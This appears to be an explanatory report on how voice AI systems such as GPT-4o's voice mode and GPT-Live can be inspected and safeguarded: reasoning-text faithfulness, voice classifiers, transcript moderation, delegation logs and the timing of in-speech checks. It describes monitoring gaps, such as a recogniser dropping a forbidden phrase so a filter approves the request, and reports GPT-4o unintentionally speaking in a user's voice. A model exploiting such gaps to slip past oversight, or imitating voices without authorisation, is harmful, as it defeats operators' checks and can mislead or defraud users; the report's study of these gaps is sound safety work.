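*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* reports results on Spoken-MQA, a benchmark of spoken maths questions. The model's accuracy was 77.3 per cent in arithmetic and 68.1 per cent on word problems, compared with 64.9 and 64.0 for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The abstract's gains of 19.1 and 6.4 per cent are relative, and correspond to 12.4 and 4.1 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 60.1 and 64.4 per cent when asked to think step by step, which makes it speak its reasoning aloud. Mini-Omni-Reasoner's replies averaged 43 words, compared with 116 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

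These results don't isolate the effect of mixing reasoning with speech, because only the new model had trained on the three million problems. A fair test would require training a second model on the same problems and letting it finish reasoning silently before it spoke. *STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison with larger blocks. Its model, based on the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4-Voice, cycles through 100 tokens of silent reasoning, 13 tokens of text to be spoken and 26 speech tokens. GSM8K is the hardest of the paper's five maths tests.

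| Version | Reasoning before the first sound | Average of five tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | none | 63.0% | 35.7% |
| All reasoning first | all of it | 79.1% | 64.9% |
| Alternating, reasoning first | up to 100 tokens | 78.7% | 58.7% |
| Alternating, speech first | none | 78.0% | 56.7% |

The alternating versions lose almost no accuracy on easy problems and six to eight points on GSM8K, where they still do far better than a model that doesn't reason at all.

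The time budget explains why the blocks can't simply be longer. The 26 speech tokens last about two seconds, and on the researchers' hardware the model generated 80 tokens a second. The next block of speech has to be ready when the current one ends, so the most reasoning that fits is:

2 × 80 − (13 + 26) = 121 tokens

On a server half as fast, the result would be 41 tokens. As Chiang and colleagues cut the blocks from 100 tokens to as few as 60, accuracy mostly fell. With fewer than 70 tokens, the model no longer reliably beat the version without reasoning. A busy server could therefore leave an inspector with less to read and give the caller worse answers.

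The newest of these experiments, *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), avoids the fixed budget. The main model finishes its reasoning while a small separate model gives the user short spoken progress updates. Accuracy on Spoken-MQA word problems averaged 87.6 per cent, with 0.36 seconds of silence during the reasoning. A version that reasoned in silence first reached 88.5 per cent but left the user waiting for 12.8 seconds. On multi-step problems, the silent version scored 85.6 per cent and *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* 60.5, but *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* is less than half the size and was trained differently, so the difference can't be attributed to the order of thinking and speaking.

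This arrangement suits inspection because the complete reasoning exists before the final answer begins. At the 40 tokens a second that Ao and colleagues assumed, 12.8 seconds is enough for about 510 tokens. A person couldn't read that much in time, but a program could.

In one of the paper's examples, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed, covers twenty feet in sixteen seconds, and is 64 seconds from shore. In its reasoning, the model dismissed "64 seconds" as a typing error for 64 feet, which would have led to an answer of 12.8 litres instead of 16. Someone reading the reasoning could have caught the mistake before the model gave any answer. The user in the example hears the wrong assumption in a progress sentence and corrects it, but the researchers only simulated that interruption.

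The progress sentences need a separate check because the small model writes the first one from the user's question alone, before any reasoning exists, and none of them fully describes the reasoning.

### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Silent text is useful for supervision only if it is connected to what the model does. The most direct evidence from a model that speaks comes from Chiang and colleagues, who replaced their model's reasoning with text from other language models. Reasoning from stronger models generally made the answers more accurate and reasoning from a weak one made them less accurate, so the answers depend on the reasoning, at least in maths. But in about 5 per cent of GSM8K replies, the model spoke a result that it had not yet calculated in the silent text, so it did some of the calculation outside that text. The researchers measured accuracy on the text that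 accompanies the speech. Scores from transcribed audio were about 3 to 6 per cent lower, with the same general trend.

*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* reports no such test. Its developers checked the order of reasoning and speech in the training data, but this doesn't show that the trained model uses its reasoning.

Other evidence comes from models that give text answers to questions about recordings. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3. The researchers cut the written reasoning short, added mistakes to it, or replaced it with filler text, and in each case the answers changed more as the damage increased. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning had almost no effect, so the answers evidently depended on what the reasoning meant.

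The same study found a much weaker connection between the reasoning and the audio. When the researchers replaced the recordings with silence, Audio Flamingo 3 often still described sounds. On one benchmark, another model rated its reasoning about silence 3.65 out of 5 for similarity to its reasoning about the real recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni more often wrote that it could hear nothing. In another test, the researchers added a voice that repeated a wrong answer, and Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy at identifying animal sounds fell from about 75 to about 25 per cent. A model's reasoning can therefore determine its answer even when that reasoning is based on sounds that weren't in the recording.

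The written text can also leave out the reason for a decision. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two speech recordings and explain which is better. Making a recording 6 decibels louder, with no other change, raised the average preference for it to 57.8 per cent, where 50 would mean no preference. Yet the explanations from one model, UniSRM, never used a word for loudness and relied on general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody". The researchers searched for particular words, so they may have missed indirect references, and judging recordings is a different task from conversation. If dialogue models have the same weakness, one that became curt with irritated callers could write sensible reasoning about appointments without mentioning the irritation.

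Accurate models don't necessarily write good reasoning text either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) scored the written reasoning of nine audio models and found that the models ranked differently on reasoning than on accuracy. One model identified a speaker's accent correctly, but its reasoning only restated the answer and cited nothing about the pronunciation. Li and colleagues call reasoning "decoration" if it has no causal effect on the answer. Their scores can't show that reasoning has no effect, because they measure properties of the text, such as coherence, and don't test whether changing the text changes the answer.

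### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some researchers are removing the written reasoning because a user in a live conversation may stop talking at any moment, and a model in the middle of a written thought then has to abandon it or answer late. *The Silent Thought* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAIR, a full-duplex model that reasons without choosing any words while it listens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, averages the tokens' embeddings weighted by those probabilities, and feeds the result into the next step. It writes ordinary text only when it replies.

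An operator could still filter FLAIR's reply, but the reasoning behind it would be a series of weighted averages over tokens. Software could log the tokens with the most weight at each step, but training doesn't reward the model for making them readable.

*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) describes a way to recover concepts from a model's middle layers when the model has written no text. For one clip with a garbled transcript, the method found "water" and "gate", then "scandal" and "president", and finally "Nixon". An inspector can use such a list to see what the model connected with the recording, but an operator can't correct it before the model speaks, as they could a draft.

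## GPT-4o's voice mode and its safeguards

In 2023, ChatGPT's voice mode was a pipeline with a relatively neutral synthetic voice, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode*. In 2024, OpenAI introduced Advanced Voice Mode, which ran on GPT-4o. It was the first mass-market voice product in which one model both processed the user's speech and generated the spoken reply.

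OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safety tests, describes a single neural network that handles text, images and sound. The network replied to speech in 320 milliseconds on average. The card doesn't explain whether the network writes words before it produces sound, so outsiders can't place it among the designs that Kyutai and the Qwen team have documented.

Advanced Voice Mode stayed on a GPT-4o-era model for about two years (Willison, *Introducing GPT-Live*, 2026). On 8 July 2026, OpenAI made GPT-Live the default for ChatGPT's voice conversations. Users can still use both older modes for features GPT-Live lacked at launch, such as screen sharing (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Live*, 2026). More than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features, so even a rare fault can affect many conversations.

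### When the model copied the user's voice

During testing, OpenAI found rare cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally spoke in a voice like the user's. In a recording the company published, the model is talking to a red teamer, a tester who looks for faults, when it bursts out with "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's.

OpenAI classes accidental voice copying as unauthorised voice generation, meaning speech in a voice the company hasn't approved. Someone could also copy a voice on purpose by playing the model a short clip of another person and asking for a speech in that voice. OpenAI's main concerns about deliberate copying are fraud and false information.

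OpenAI attributes some of the accidental cases to very short and often inaudible messages from the user, for example when someone coughed or was driving with the phone in hands-free mode. OpenAI adds that live audio involves more turns than typed chat, and that more of them are cut off or malformed.

GPT-4o may also imitate the user's voice because of how it gets its permitted one. OpenAI puts a voice sample in the system message and trains the model to reply in that voice, much as PersonaPlex copies the sample in its prompt. But the user's speech is also part of the input, so the model always has a second voice it could continue. If the user's turn contains only a cough, the model has little to answer and may become more likely to continue the user's side of the conversation. OpenAI has not confirmed this mechanism. A cascaded pipeline can't make the same mistake because its synthesiser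 never receives the user's audio.

A transcript could not have revealed the copied voice, because it records only the words. Suppose the clinic's assistant says, "No! Thursday is better for me," with the second sentence in the patient's voice. The log labels speech by whose turn it is, so it would attribute both sentences to the assistant. A careful reader might find the words odd, but if the copied voice had instead said, "Would ten o'clock suit you?", the log would look normal.

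### Preset voices and the voice classifier

OpenAI used two safeguards against this. The first was to train the model on example replies in a set of preset voices, which OpenAI recorded with actors. This made other voices less likely but didn't rule them out, and the card still lists unintentional voice generation as a weakness of the model.

The second safeguard was a separate classifier that checks the sound itself. While GPT-4o generates audio, the classifier compares the speaker with the preset voice chosen for the conversation. If they don't match, it blocks the output and the conversation ends. OpenAI's tests included speech in its other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and a range of human recordings.

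OpenAI reports the classifier's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall, the share of real faults it catches.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Suppose the classifier checks 1,000 English conversations, and GPT-4o uses a wrong voice in 96 of them:

| | Classifier stops the conversation | Classifier lets it continue |
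|---|---|---|
| Wrong voice | 96 | 0 |
| Permitted voice | 4 | 900 |

Precision = 96 / (96 + 4) = 0.96

Recall = 96 / (96 + 0) = 1.0

In the other languages, 95 of every 100 alarms would be correct.

OpenAI's claim of catching 100 per cent covers only "meaningful deviations" from the permitted voice, and the company doesn't give the number of test cases. A classifier that catches all 96 faults in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. OpenAI measured performance "over a conversation", so a fault may count as caught even if the user heard some of it. A classifier needs a little sound before it can recognise a voice, and OpenAI doesn't say how much.

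Precision depends on how common the fault is. In the example, the classifier wrongly stops 4 of 904 normal conversations, or 0.44 per cent. If a wrong voice appeared in only one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations would produce 100 real faults and about 4,400 false alarms, and precision would fall to about 2 per cent. The real figures may be very different, because OpenAI didn't publish the mix of conversations in its test.

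OpenAI acknowledges that the system disconnects more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. The figure for these languages comes from a sample of roughly the 20 most widely spoken, and OpenAI notes that performance varies between them. The average could therefore hide a high rate of false alarms in a particular language.

The classifier checks whose voice the output sounds like. It would let through a threat spoken in the permitted voice, so OpenAI needed other safeguards for what the model said.

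### Moderating transcripts of the conversation

OpenAI checks the words spoken in voice mode with its existing text moderation model, which reads transcripts of both the user's speech and GPT-4o's. If it finds content in certain high-severity categories, the system blocks the output. For erotic and violent speech, OpenAI describes a check on the user's request only.

The moderation model works from transcripts recovered by a speech recogniser, so it can't detect when the recogniser drops a phrase or replaces it with a more ordinary one, as Whisper did with invented words in the GSLM2 tests.

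Sounds without words are a larger gap in the safeguards. OpenAI says it didn't design its safeguards against erotic and violent speech to cover sound effects or non-verbal sounds, such as moans, screams and gunshots. It had some evidence that GPT-4o refuses requests for sound effects in general. OpenAI also built filters to detect music in the output, and it instructed the model not to sing at all during the first limited release.

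A model that receives the user's audio directly can also infer things about the user from their voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and the share of correct refusals rose from 83 per cent in an early version to 98 per cent in the released one. It also trained the model to refuse questions such as how intelligent a speaker is, and to hedge when asked about an accent. The share of correct responses to such questions rose from 60 to 84 per cent. A transcript shows the model's guess about a speaker if the model states it aloud, but wouldn't show a guess that only changed how the model treated the user.

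### Comparing safety in text and in audio

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o was as safe in speech as in writing. It converted the prompts from existing written safety tests to audio with Voice Engine, its own synthesiser. GPT-4o replied in speech, and a standard text classifier graded the transcript of each reply. The table gives the share of replies that passed.

| Test | GPT-4o already in use, text | Voice version, text | Voice version, audio |
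|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe replies | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Doesn't refuse harmless requests | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Avoids illegal sexual content | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Avoids help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

All three columns were at 1.0 for extremist propaganda, violent wrongdoing and instructions for self-harm.

The results support OpenAI's conclusion that refusals learned in text carry over to speech. They don't show that speech is safer, since the differences are small and the card doesn't give the number of prompts. The grader read only the words, as in Moshi's toxicity test.

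OpenAI acknowledges in the card that synthesised prompts have limits. The synthesiser may garble the question, so a wrong answer can result from the audio rather than the model. Equations and computer code are especially hard to read aloud. OpenAI's example of a bad prompt is a question about transformations of polynomials, full of brackets and symbols. Its example of a good one is a question about how much more light a telescope gathers than an eye.

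Clear synthetic speech also differs from the way people talk. OpenAI tested different accents, using 27 English voice samples from people in many countries, and found no overall difference in safety behaviour. But it says the tests may not capture the effects of intonation, background noise or several people talking at once. Elsewhere in the card, it reports anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o became less safe with poor-quality audio, background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted it. The high scores therefore come from easier conditions than a call from a car or a crowded waiting room.

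Two years later, for the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI supplemented synthesised prompts with recordings from people who had agreed to share their speech. The real conversations were often longer and more ambiguous, and some users kept pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. OpenAI concluded that good results on synthesised prompts may not carry over to everyday use. The card also reports that early red teaming, with no safeguards outside the model, found GPT-Live already compliant on voice cloning and impersonation, but it gives no figures comparable to the classifier's precision and recall.

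### Whose words are in the input transcript?

Developers can build on similar speech models through OpenAI's Realtime API. The current speech model in OpenAI's guide is gpt-realtime-2.1. A separate recogniser can transcribe the user's speech, but OpenAI leaves this off by default. When a developer turns it on, the system attaches the transcript to the user's message but doesn't send it to the speech model, according to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference.

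OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example of a mismatch in which the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", but the speech model correctly replied, "Got it, you had an auto accident." A missing phrase is harder to spot than this kind of error. In a forum post, *Realtime Transcription Mismatch and gpt 4o transcribe latest*, a developer reports transcripts that omitted phrases present in the audio and others that included phrases absent from it. The post describes one person's experience and doesn't say how often this happened.

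A phrase missing from the transcript matters if the application moderates requests. By default, the speech model replies as soon as the software detects that the user has finished, perhaps before the transcript arrives. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* guide describes how to switch off automatic replies so that the application can check the input before requesting a response. This adds some delay. But if the recogniser leaves out the forbidden part of a request, the filter will approve the rest, and the speech model will answer the full recording.

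An application could close this gap by using the Realtime API to delete the audio message and insert the approved transcript as text. The speech model would then reply to the words the filter had checked, as in a pipeline, but would no longer receive the caller's tone.

The other remedy is to ask the speech model itself for a transcript. In the examples from November 2025, OpenAI estimated that this cost 16 to 22 times as much as the separate recogniser if the model used the whole conversation as context, and three to five times as much if it used only the latest turn.

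### How the output text relates to the sound

Every audio reply from the Realtime API comes with a transcript. OpenAI's Java library describes it, in *Class ResponseAudioTranscriptDeltaEvent*, as a "model-generated transcription of audio output". This suggests that the speech model writes the text itself and derives it from the audio, but the wording is too brief to establish which the model produces first. Moshi's text stream also looks like a transcript, although Moshi predicts each text token before the matching sound.

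The application receives GPT-4o's text and audio as finished output, so it can't change a word of the text to see whether the audio changes. It can only compare the two, and even a perfect match wouldn't show which the model generated first.

The transcript can still help to stop a reply, because the model usually generates text faster than the audio plays. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* guide describes output guardrails, which are developer-written checks that can cut off a response. By default, they run on every 100 characters of transcript and again at the end, so they can often act before the user hears the forbidden words.

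A check every 100 characters means one about every 17 English words, or nearly seven seconds of speech at 150 words a minute. A short reply such as "Yes, take the fifteen milligram tablets tonight" would be checked only once, when its transcript was complete. Developers can shorten the interval, but the guardrails run alongside the response, so a slow check may finish after the audio has started. The guardrails also can't detect a copied voice because, like OpenAI's text moderation, they check only text.

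The record is weakest when a caller interrupts. The application then needs to remove the part of the reply that the caller didn't hear. OpenAI explains that the speech model lacks the information to align the transcript precisely with the audio, so the system can cut the audio at the right millisecond but doesn't provide a transcript cut at the same point. OpenAI adds that the system keeps no final transcript of interrupted replies. An auditor who wants to know whether the caller heard a particular word therefore needs the audio and the time at which playback stopped.

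The log doesn't always include the audio. The developer kit leaves it out of its local history by default, and the event that marks the end of a response contains the transcript but not the audio. To keep a recording, the application has to save the audio as it arrives.

OpenAI's guide also shows how to make a Realtime model read a fixed text aloud. The application removes the earlier conversation from the request and tells the model to "say exactly the following". But OpenAI warns that the model may not follow instructions.

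### What GPT-Realtime and GPT-Live expose

The choice of model affects what a tester can measure. *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* (Brückner, 2026) describes tests by Parloa, which makes voice agents for businesses. Parloa compared GPT-Live-1 with GPT-Realtime, an earlier model, and with dedicated speech recognisers from Azure and Deepgram. GPT-Live-1 supplied a transcript of the caller's speech directly. GPT-Realtime had no built-in way to do this in Parloa's setup, so the testers asked it to repeat what it had heard.

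Repeating a value back to a caller tests the model's speech output as well as its speech recognition. Brückner gives the example of a caller whose booking reference is AB7K42. The model captures the reference correctly and the booking system can use it, but the model reads it back to the caller as "AB7K4". Someone who listened only to the confirmation would think the recognition had failed.

During the preview of GPT-Live-1, Parloa could compare the transcript, the information that the model passed to another system, and the model's spoken repetition. In English and German tests with codes, the transcript matched the information passed on, apart from capitals and punctuation. The spoken repetition was clearly less accurate on some codes. Its accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower in some tests with simpler instructions, so a score based on repetition depends heavily on the prompt.

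The match is good evidence that GPT-Live's transcript contains what the model passes on, at least for codes in two languages. It doesn't show that the model's own replies depend on the transcript. Brückner also found that about 20 per cent of the test items changed between right and wrong when Parloa repeated a test with the same audio and settings. For example, a model could get 80 out of 100 codes right in both runs even though it corrected ten earlier mistakes and made ten new ones. An auditor who replays a disputed call may therefore get a different result than the caller did.

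One of Parloa's three measurements has since changed. In the preview, GPT-Live sent the application a text field when it passed on a task. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* now describes an event with an ID and timing information, and an application that runs its own backend has to supply the content of the request. Brückner warns that such signals can disappear between versions and that testers need to recheck them with each one.

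The table compares the records that the two interfaces currently offer, based on that guide, the Realtime documentation and OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*.

| Record | Realtime API | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|
| User's words | Optional transcript from a separate recogniser | Transcript fragments during the session |
| Model's words | Transcript with each audio reply | Transcript fragments during the session |
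| Timing | Text and audio can't be aligned precisely | Approximate start and end time for each fragment |
| End of a spoken reply | Marked by an event | No event |
| Recording | Application saves the audio | Stereo recording if the developer turns storage on |

GPT-Live records the caller and the model on separate channels, so an auditor can listen to either one alone. Storage is off by default. When enabled, it keeps recordings available for 30 days. If the model must read a legal disclosure word for word, OpenAI advises developers to check the audio itself.

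## GPT-Live: checking a model that listens and speaks at once

In the Realtime API, a developer can switch off automatic replies and check what the caller said before the model answers. GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex voice model, has no pause for that check. According to OpenAI, it processes the caller's audio while it produces its own, and decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. For harder work, it delegates to a second model that reasons in text. Some of what the caller hears therefore begins as text that a developer can check, and the rest comes directly from the voice model.

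### Two models behind one voice

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant, "Have you got anything on Thursday afternoon?" GPT-Live can say "Let me have a look" while the text model searches the diary. If the patient adds "but not before three", GPT-Live processes that while it is still talking. When the text model returns the free times, GPT-Live works them into the conversation.

ChatGPT used GPT-5.5 as the text model when GPT-Live came out in July 2026. Users of GPT-Live-1 can choose how much the text model reasons, while the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini uses only the fast version, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Developers got access to GPT-Live-1 on 10 September. They can pair it with a model such as GPT-6 Astra or with another company's model, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1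 in the API* (2026).

Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe how OpenAI separates the two jobs. A fast path carries audio between the caller and the voice model and does little else. Delegation, tools and the application's own policies run on a separate path, so a slow diary search delays its own result but not the audio. Policy checks on that path can't delay the audio either, which is a drawback for supervision.

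OpenAI hasn't published GPT-Live's detailed architecture, parameter count or training data. In July, *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* also listed latency, the knowledge cutoff and the price for developers as undisclosed. OpenAI has since measured how quickly GPT-Live-1 starts to reply after a user finishes a turn, and reports large gains over GPT-Realtime-2.1. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* gives the cutoff as 31 July 2025 and the price as five cents a minute plus the cost of the text model.

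The most important missing detail for an inspector is whether GPT-Live-1 writes each piece of its response before producing the matching sound, as Moshi does. OpenAI says that the model "natively provides ASR transcripts and response text", but it doesn't give this order or say whether changing the response text would change the sound. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* names Qwen's Thinker–Talker design as a precedent for GPT-Live, but Qwen's Talker speaks what the Thinker writes, while GPT-Live's voice model can hold a conversation without the text model.

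### OpenAI's case against pipelines and turns

OpenAI makes the familiar objections that the cascade loses information between models and that its replies are "slow and stilted". It also objects that developers have to coordinate the separate stages whenever a caller interrupts or changes direction.

A single speech model such as Advanced Voice Mode solved part of the problem, in OpenAI's view, but still worked in turns. A small program called a turn detector used silence to guess when the user had finished, and the large model couldn't start until the detector had decided. Uberti and Malkani explain that guessing too soon cut the user off, while guessing too late made the reply feel sluggish. A pause for thought or a passing lorry could also mistakenly end the turn. GPT-Live removes the detector from the audio path and leaves the decision to the voice model, which has heard the whole conversation.

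There is good evidence that voice models work better without fixed turns. People preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7 per cent of matched conversations lasting five to ten minutes. On Full Duplex Bench, which tests pauses, interruptions and turn-taking, GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less often than earlier turn-based systems, probably because learners often pause mid-sentence to search for a word.

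The evidence against cascades is more limited, and most of it comes from customers. One customer, which handles calls from patients, removed 23,000 lines of code when it replaced its cascade. Yelp reported better turn-taking and accuracy than with its "traditional voice architecture". Neither comparison is strong evidence about the best current cascades, such as Eleven Realtime, which did well on Artificial Analysis' version of the turn-taking test.

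GPT-Live's largest gains depend on a text model. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2 per cent at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 45.3 per cent for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, the scores were 75.2 and 0.7 per cent. OpenAI has kept the cascade's main strength, a text model for difficult reasoning, but moved it out of the path between the caller's voice and the reply.

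### What delegation makes readable

OpenAI shows how delegation works in a short sample program that connects GPT-Live-1 to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. When the voice model delegates a question, the application passes the conversation so far to Codex and asks for an answer in "two short spoken sentences". Codex may read the project's files but not change them. The application receives the answer as text, then sends it to GPT-Live-1 with the delegation's ID.

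Between those last two steps, the developer can insert a check that corrects the answer or withholds it. The caller may not notice an extra second for the check, because GPT-Live-1 keeps talking while the work goes on, whereas in a pipeline the caller waits in silence.

At the clinic, a log of the delegation could contain the question, the diary search and the result, "Thursday: 3.30 or 4.15", linked by one ID. A developer's server can also attach to a running session. According to OpenAI, the server then receives transcript fragments from both sides, delegation events and events from the text model's work. A monitoring program could use these to follow a call without handling the audio.

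However, checking the returned result controls the information GPT-Live-1 receives, but only indirectly what it says, because the model composes its own sentence from the result. In a pipeline, the written reply is the source text for the speech. With GPT-Live-1, an application could approve "3.30 or 4.15" and the patient could still hear "half past four". Parloa's tests give some reason to worry about this, since the model passed on certain codes correctly and then said them wrongly.

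The voice model also decides when to delegate. In OpenAI's sample session, the developer tells it to delegate "requests needing current information". A patient's question such as "Can I take two of these tonight?" doesn't obviously need current information, so the voice model might answer it alone, and the log would show no delegation request, tool call or result. The clinic could instruct the model to delegate every question about medicines, which would help, but the software still wouldn't enforce that instruction.

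| Part of the call | Is it text before it is sound? | What can an application that runs the backend do first? |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the text model | yes | change or block it |
| Tool calls | yes | change or block them |
| Returned result | yes | change or block it |
| Voice model's wording of the result | undisclosed | mute the audio |
| Answers without delegation | undisclosed | mute the audio |
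| "Mm-hm" and other signs of listening | undisclosed | mute the audio |

LiveKit, whose software can run GPT-Live, warns that the application has no command to create, cancel or shorten a response. The application can mute the audio, but the model keeps talking until it stops on its own. Developers can add to the model's context during a call but can't remove anything from it. If the clinic's software mutes a dangerous sentence, the model may carry on as though the patient had heard it, unless the software adds a note to the context saying that the patient didn't.

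### Turning overlapping speech into a record

GPT-Live doesn't work in turns, but much of the software around it does. Uberti and Malkani give ChatGPT's conversation view and "parts of our analytics and safety infrastructure" as examples. A server therefore divides the overlapping speech into separate messages, using partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor. The newest message is provisional, so its words, timing and even speaker can change as more sound arrives. The server makes the message final once one speaker has held the floor for long enough.

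The history becomes fragmented if the server finalises messages too early, but waiting delays every feature that needs the transcript. OpenAI therefore keeps two versions, a provisional one for the screen and a final one for the analytics logs. Uberti and Malkani don't say which version the safety software uses. The provisional one would let it act sooner, but the server might later correct the words it acted on or attribute them to the other speaker.

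Short acknowledgements are a particular problem. Suppose the patient says, "So I take the whole strip tonight and start again on Monday," and the assistant says "mm-hm" after "tonight". The sound may have signalled only listening, but the patient could take it as a yes. Uberti and Malkani write that a brief acknowledgement during the user's speech shouldn't necessarily become a separate message. The final record could therefore omit the "mm-hm", and an auditor would need an audio recording to find it.

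In a long call, the conversation eventually outgrows the model's context window, so the system prepares a second copy of the model with a shortened version of the conversation. Both copies run side by side until the second is ready to take over, and the caller doesn't notice the switch. If the assistant then fails to account for an allergy that the patient mentioned half an hour earlier, an auditor would need the shortened version as well as the transcript, because the transcript would show the allergy but not whether the shortened version included it.

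The system can also act before the user hears about it. The clinic's diary might already contain the new appointment while the patient is still hearing "Let me have a look". OpenAI tells developers to track the transcript, the audio they have played and the text model's progress separately. By August, ChatGPT Voice could also control a user's computer through the desktop app, where a mistaken action may be harder to undo than a wrong appointment.

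### Safeguards that act during speech

OpenAI trained the voice models to answer safely and added further safeguards. The first is a set of checks, run during the conversation, on what the user says and what the model generates. OpenAI designed these checks to match those for its text models, with some additions for voice. It doesn't say whether they use transcripts, audio or both, so it is unclear whether they can catch a threatening tone.

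When a check finds something potentially unsafe, the system can interrupt the model or steer it towards a safer response. It can also play a spoken safety message and show support resources, such as a crisis helpline, on the screen. In higher-risk cases, it ends the conversation. For biological and chemical risks, automated monitors can also end the call, and OpenAI can make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it.

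Other safeguards restrict GPT-Live to a set of predefined voices, as the classifier did in Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI gives no error rates for GPT-Live's checks. Its account describes GPT-Live as it worked in ChatGPT two months before developers got access, so a clinic that uses the API should test which of these responses its callers would get.

The checks run while the user is listening, so their speed determines how much the user hears. OpenAI publishes no latency for them, and the following timeline is only an illustration. Suppose GPT-Live tells a patient:

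"You can safely take four of those tablets tonight, and another four in the morning."

At 150 words a minute, the model says 2.5 words a second. If the patient hears each word as soon as the model generates it, and a check can recognise the danger only after the eighth word, "tablets", the patient will have heard 3.2 seconds of the sentence before the check can recognise it.

| Time the check takes | Sound stops at | Full words heard after "tablets" | Last full word |
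|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.7 s | 1 | "tonight" |
| 1 s | 4.2 s | 2 | "and" |
| 2 s | 5.2 s | 5 | "in" |

In every row, the patient hears the dangerous advice before the check stops the speech. Even the fastest check cuts off only the part about the morning. A check that waited for the finished message would stop nothing, because the whole sentence takes six seconds to say.

If the system held the sound back in a two-second buffer, a half-second check could stop it at 3.2 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.7 seconds, just after "You can safely take". But, as with Moshi, the buffer would delay every reply and every reaction to an interruption. Uberti and Malkani write that OpenAI minimised buffering throughout the system, so the real buffer is probably short.

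Interrupting the model can also make a sentence more dangerous. If the model was about to say "You can safely take four of those tablets only if your doctor has told you to", stopping it after "tablets" would leave out the condition. The spoken safety message can correct what the patient has just heard, and it reaches someone who is driving or has the phone to their ear and may not see text on a screen.

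### Tests with real and synthetic speech

OpenAI built two new sets of safety tests for GPT-Live, one from real conversations and one from invented prompts.

For the production prompts, which come from the real conversations, OpenAI filtered out ineligible recordings and took steps to reduce personal information. It then transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated that response for safety. In this description, OpenAI doesn't explain what the transcript was for or whether a person or a machine listened to the response. If the evaluator read only the words, this test, like OpenAI's 2024 tests, couldn't detect a change of tone.

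OpenAI created the synthetic prompts by generating text from its own safety policies, targeting difficult or rare cases. It then converted the text into speech and gave the audio to the model.

The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the larger of the two models behind Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). Higher is better.

| Category | AVM, production | GPT-Live-1, production | AVM, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
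|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | not tested | not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

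OpenAI evaluated the safety of the replies, so a score of 0.97 doesn't mean that the checks during speech catch 97 per cent of dangerous requests. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, however, describes some of these scores as the share of queries the model "flagged".

The clearest improvement is in illicit behaviour, where GPT-Live-1 did much better on both sets. GPT-Live-1 mini gained even more on the production prompts, rising from 0.60 to 0.94. But OpenAI's choice of prompts favours the new models. It built the production set around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode had not given ideal responses, and aimed the synthetic set at areas where its existing models were weakest. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10 per cent of prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the first model failed, the first will score 0 and the second about 90 per cent, although they are equally safe.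 OpenAI's selection was evidently much less strict, since Advanced Voice Mode still scored 0.96 in two categories. OpenAI warns that neither set shows how often the models fail in normal use.

Two scores fell, both on the production prompts. GPT-Live-1 dropped from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance, and GPT-Live-1 mini from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content. OpenAI reports that neither drop is statistically significant, but doesn't give the number of prompts. A standard test for two separate samples shows roughly how many it would take for the larger drop to count as significant at the 95 per cent level:

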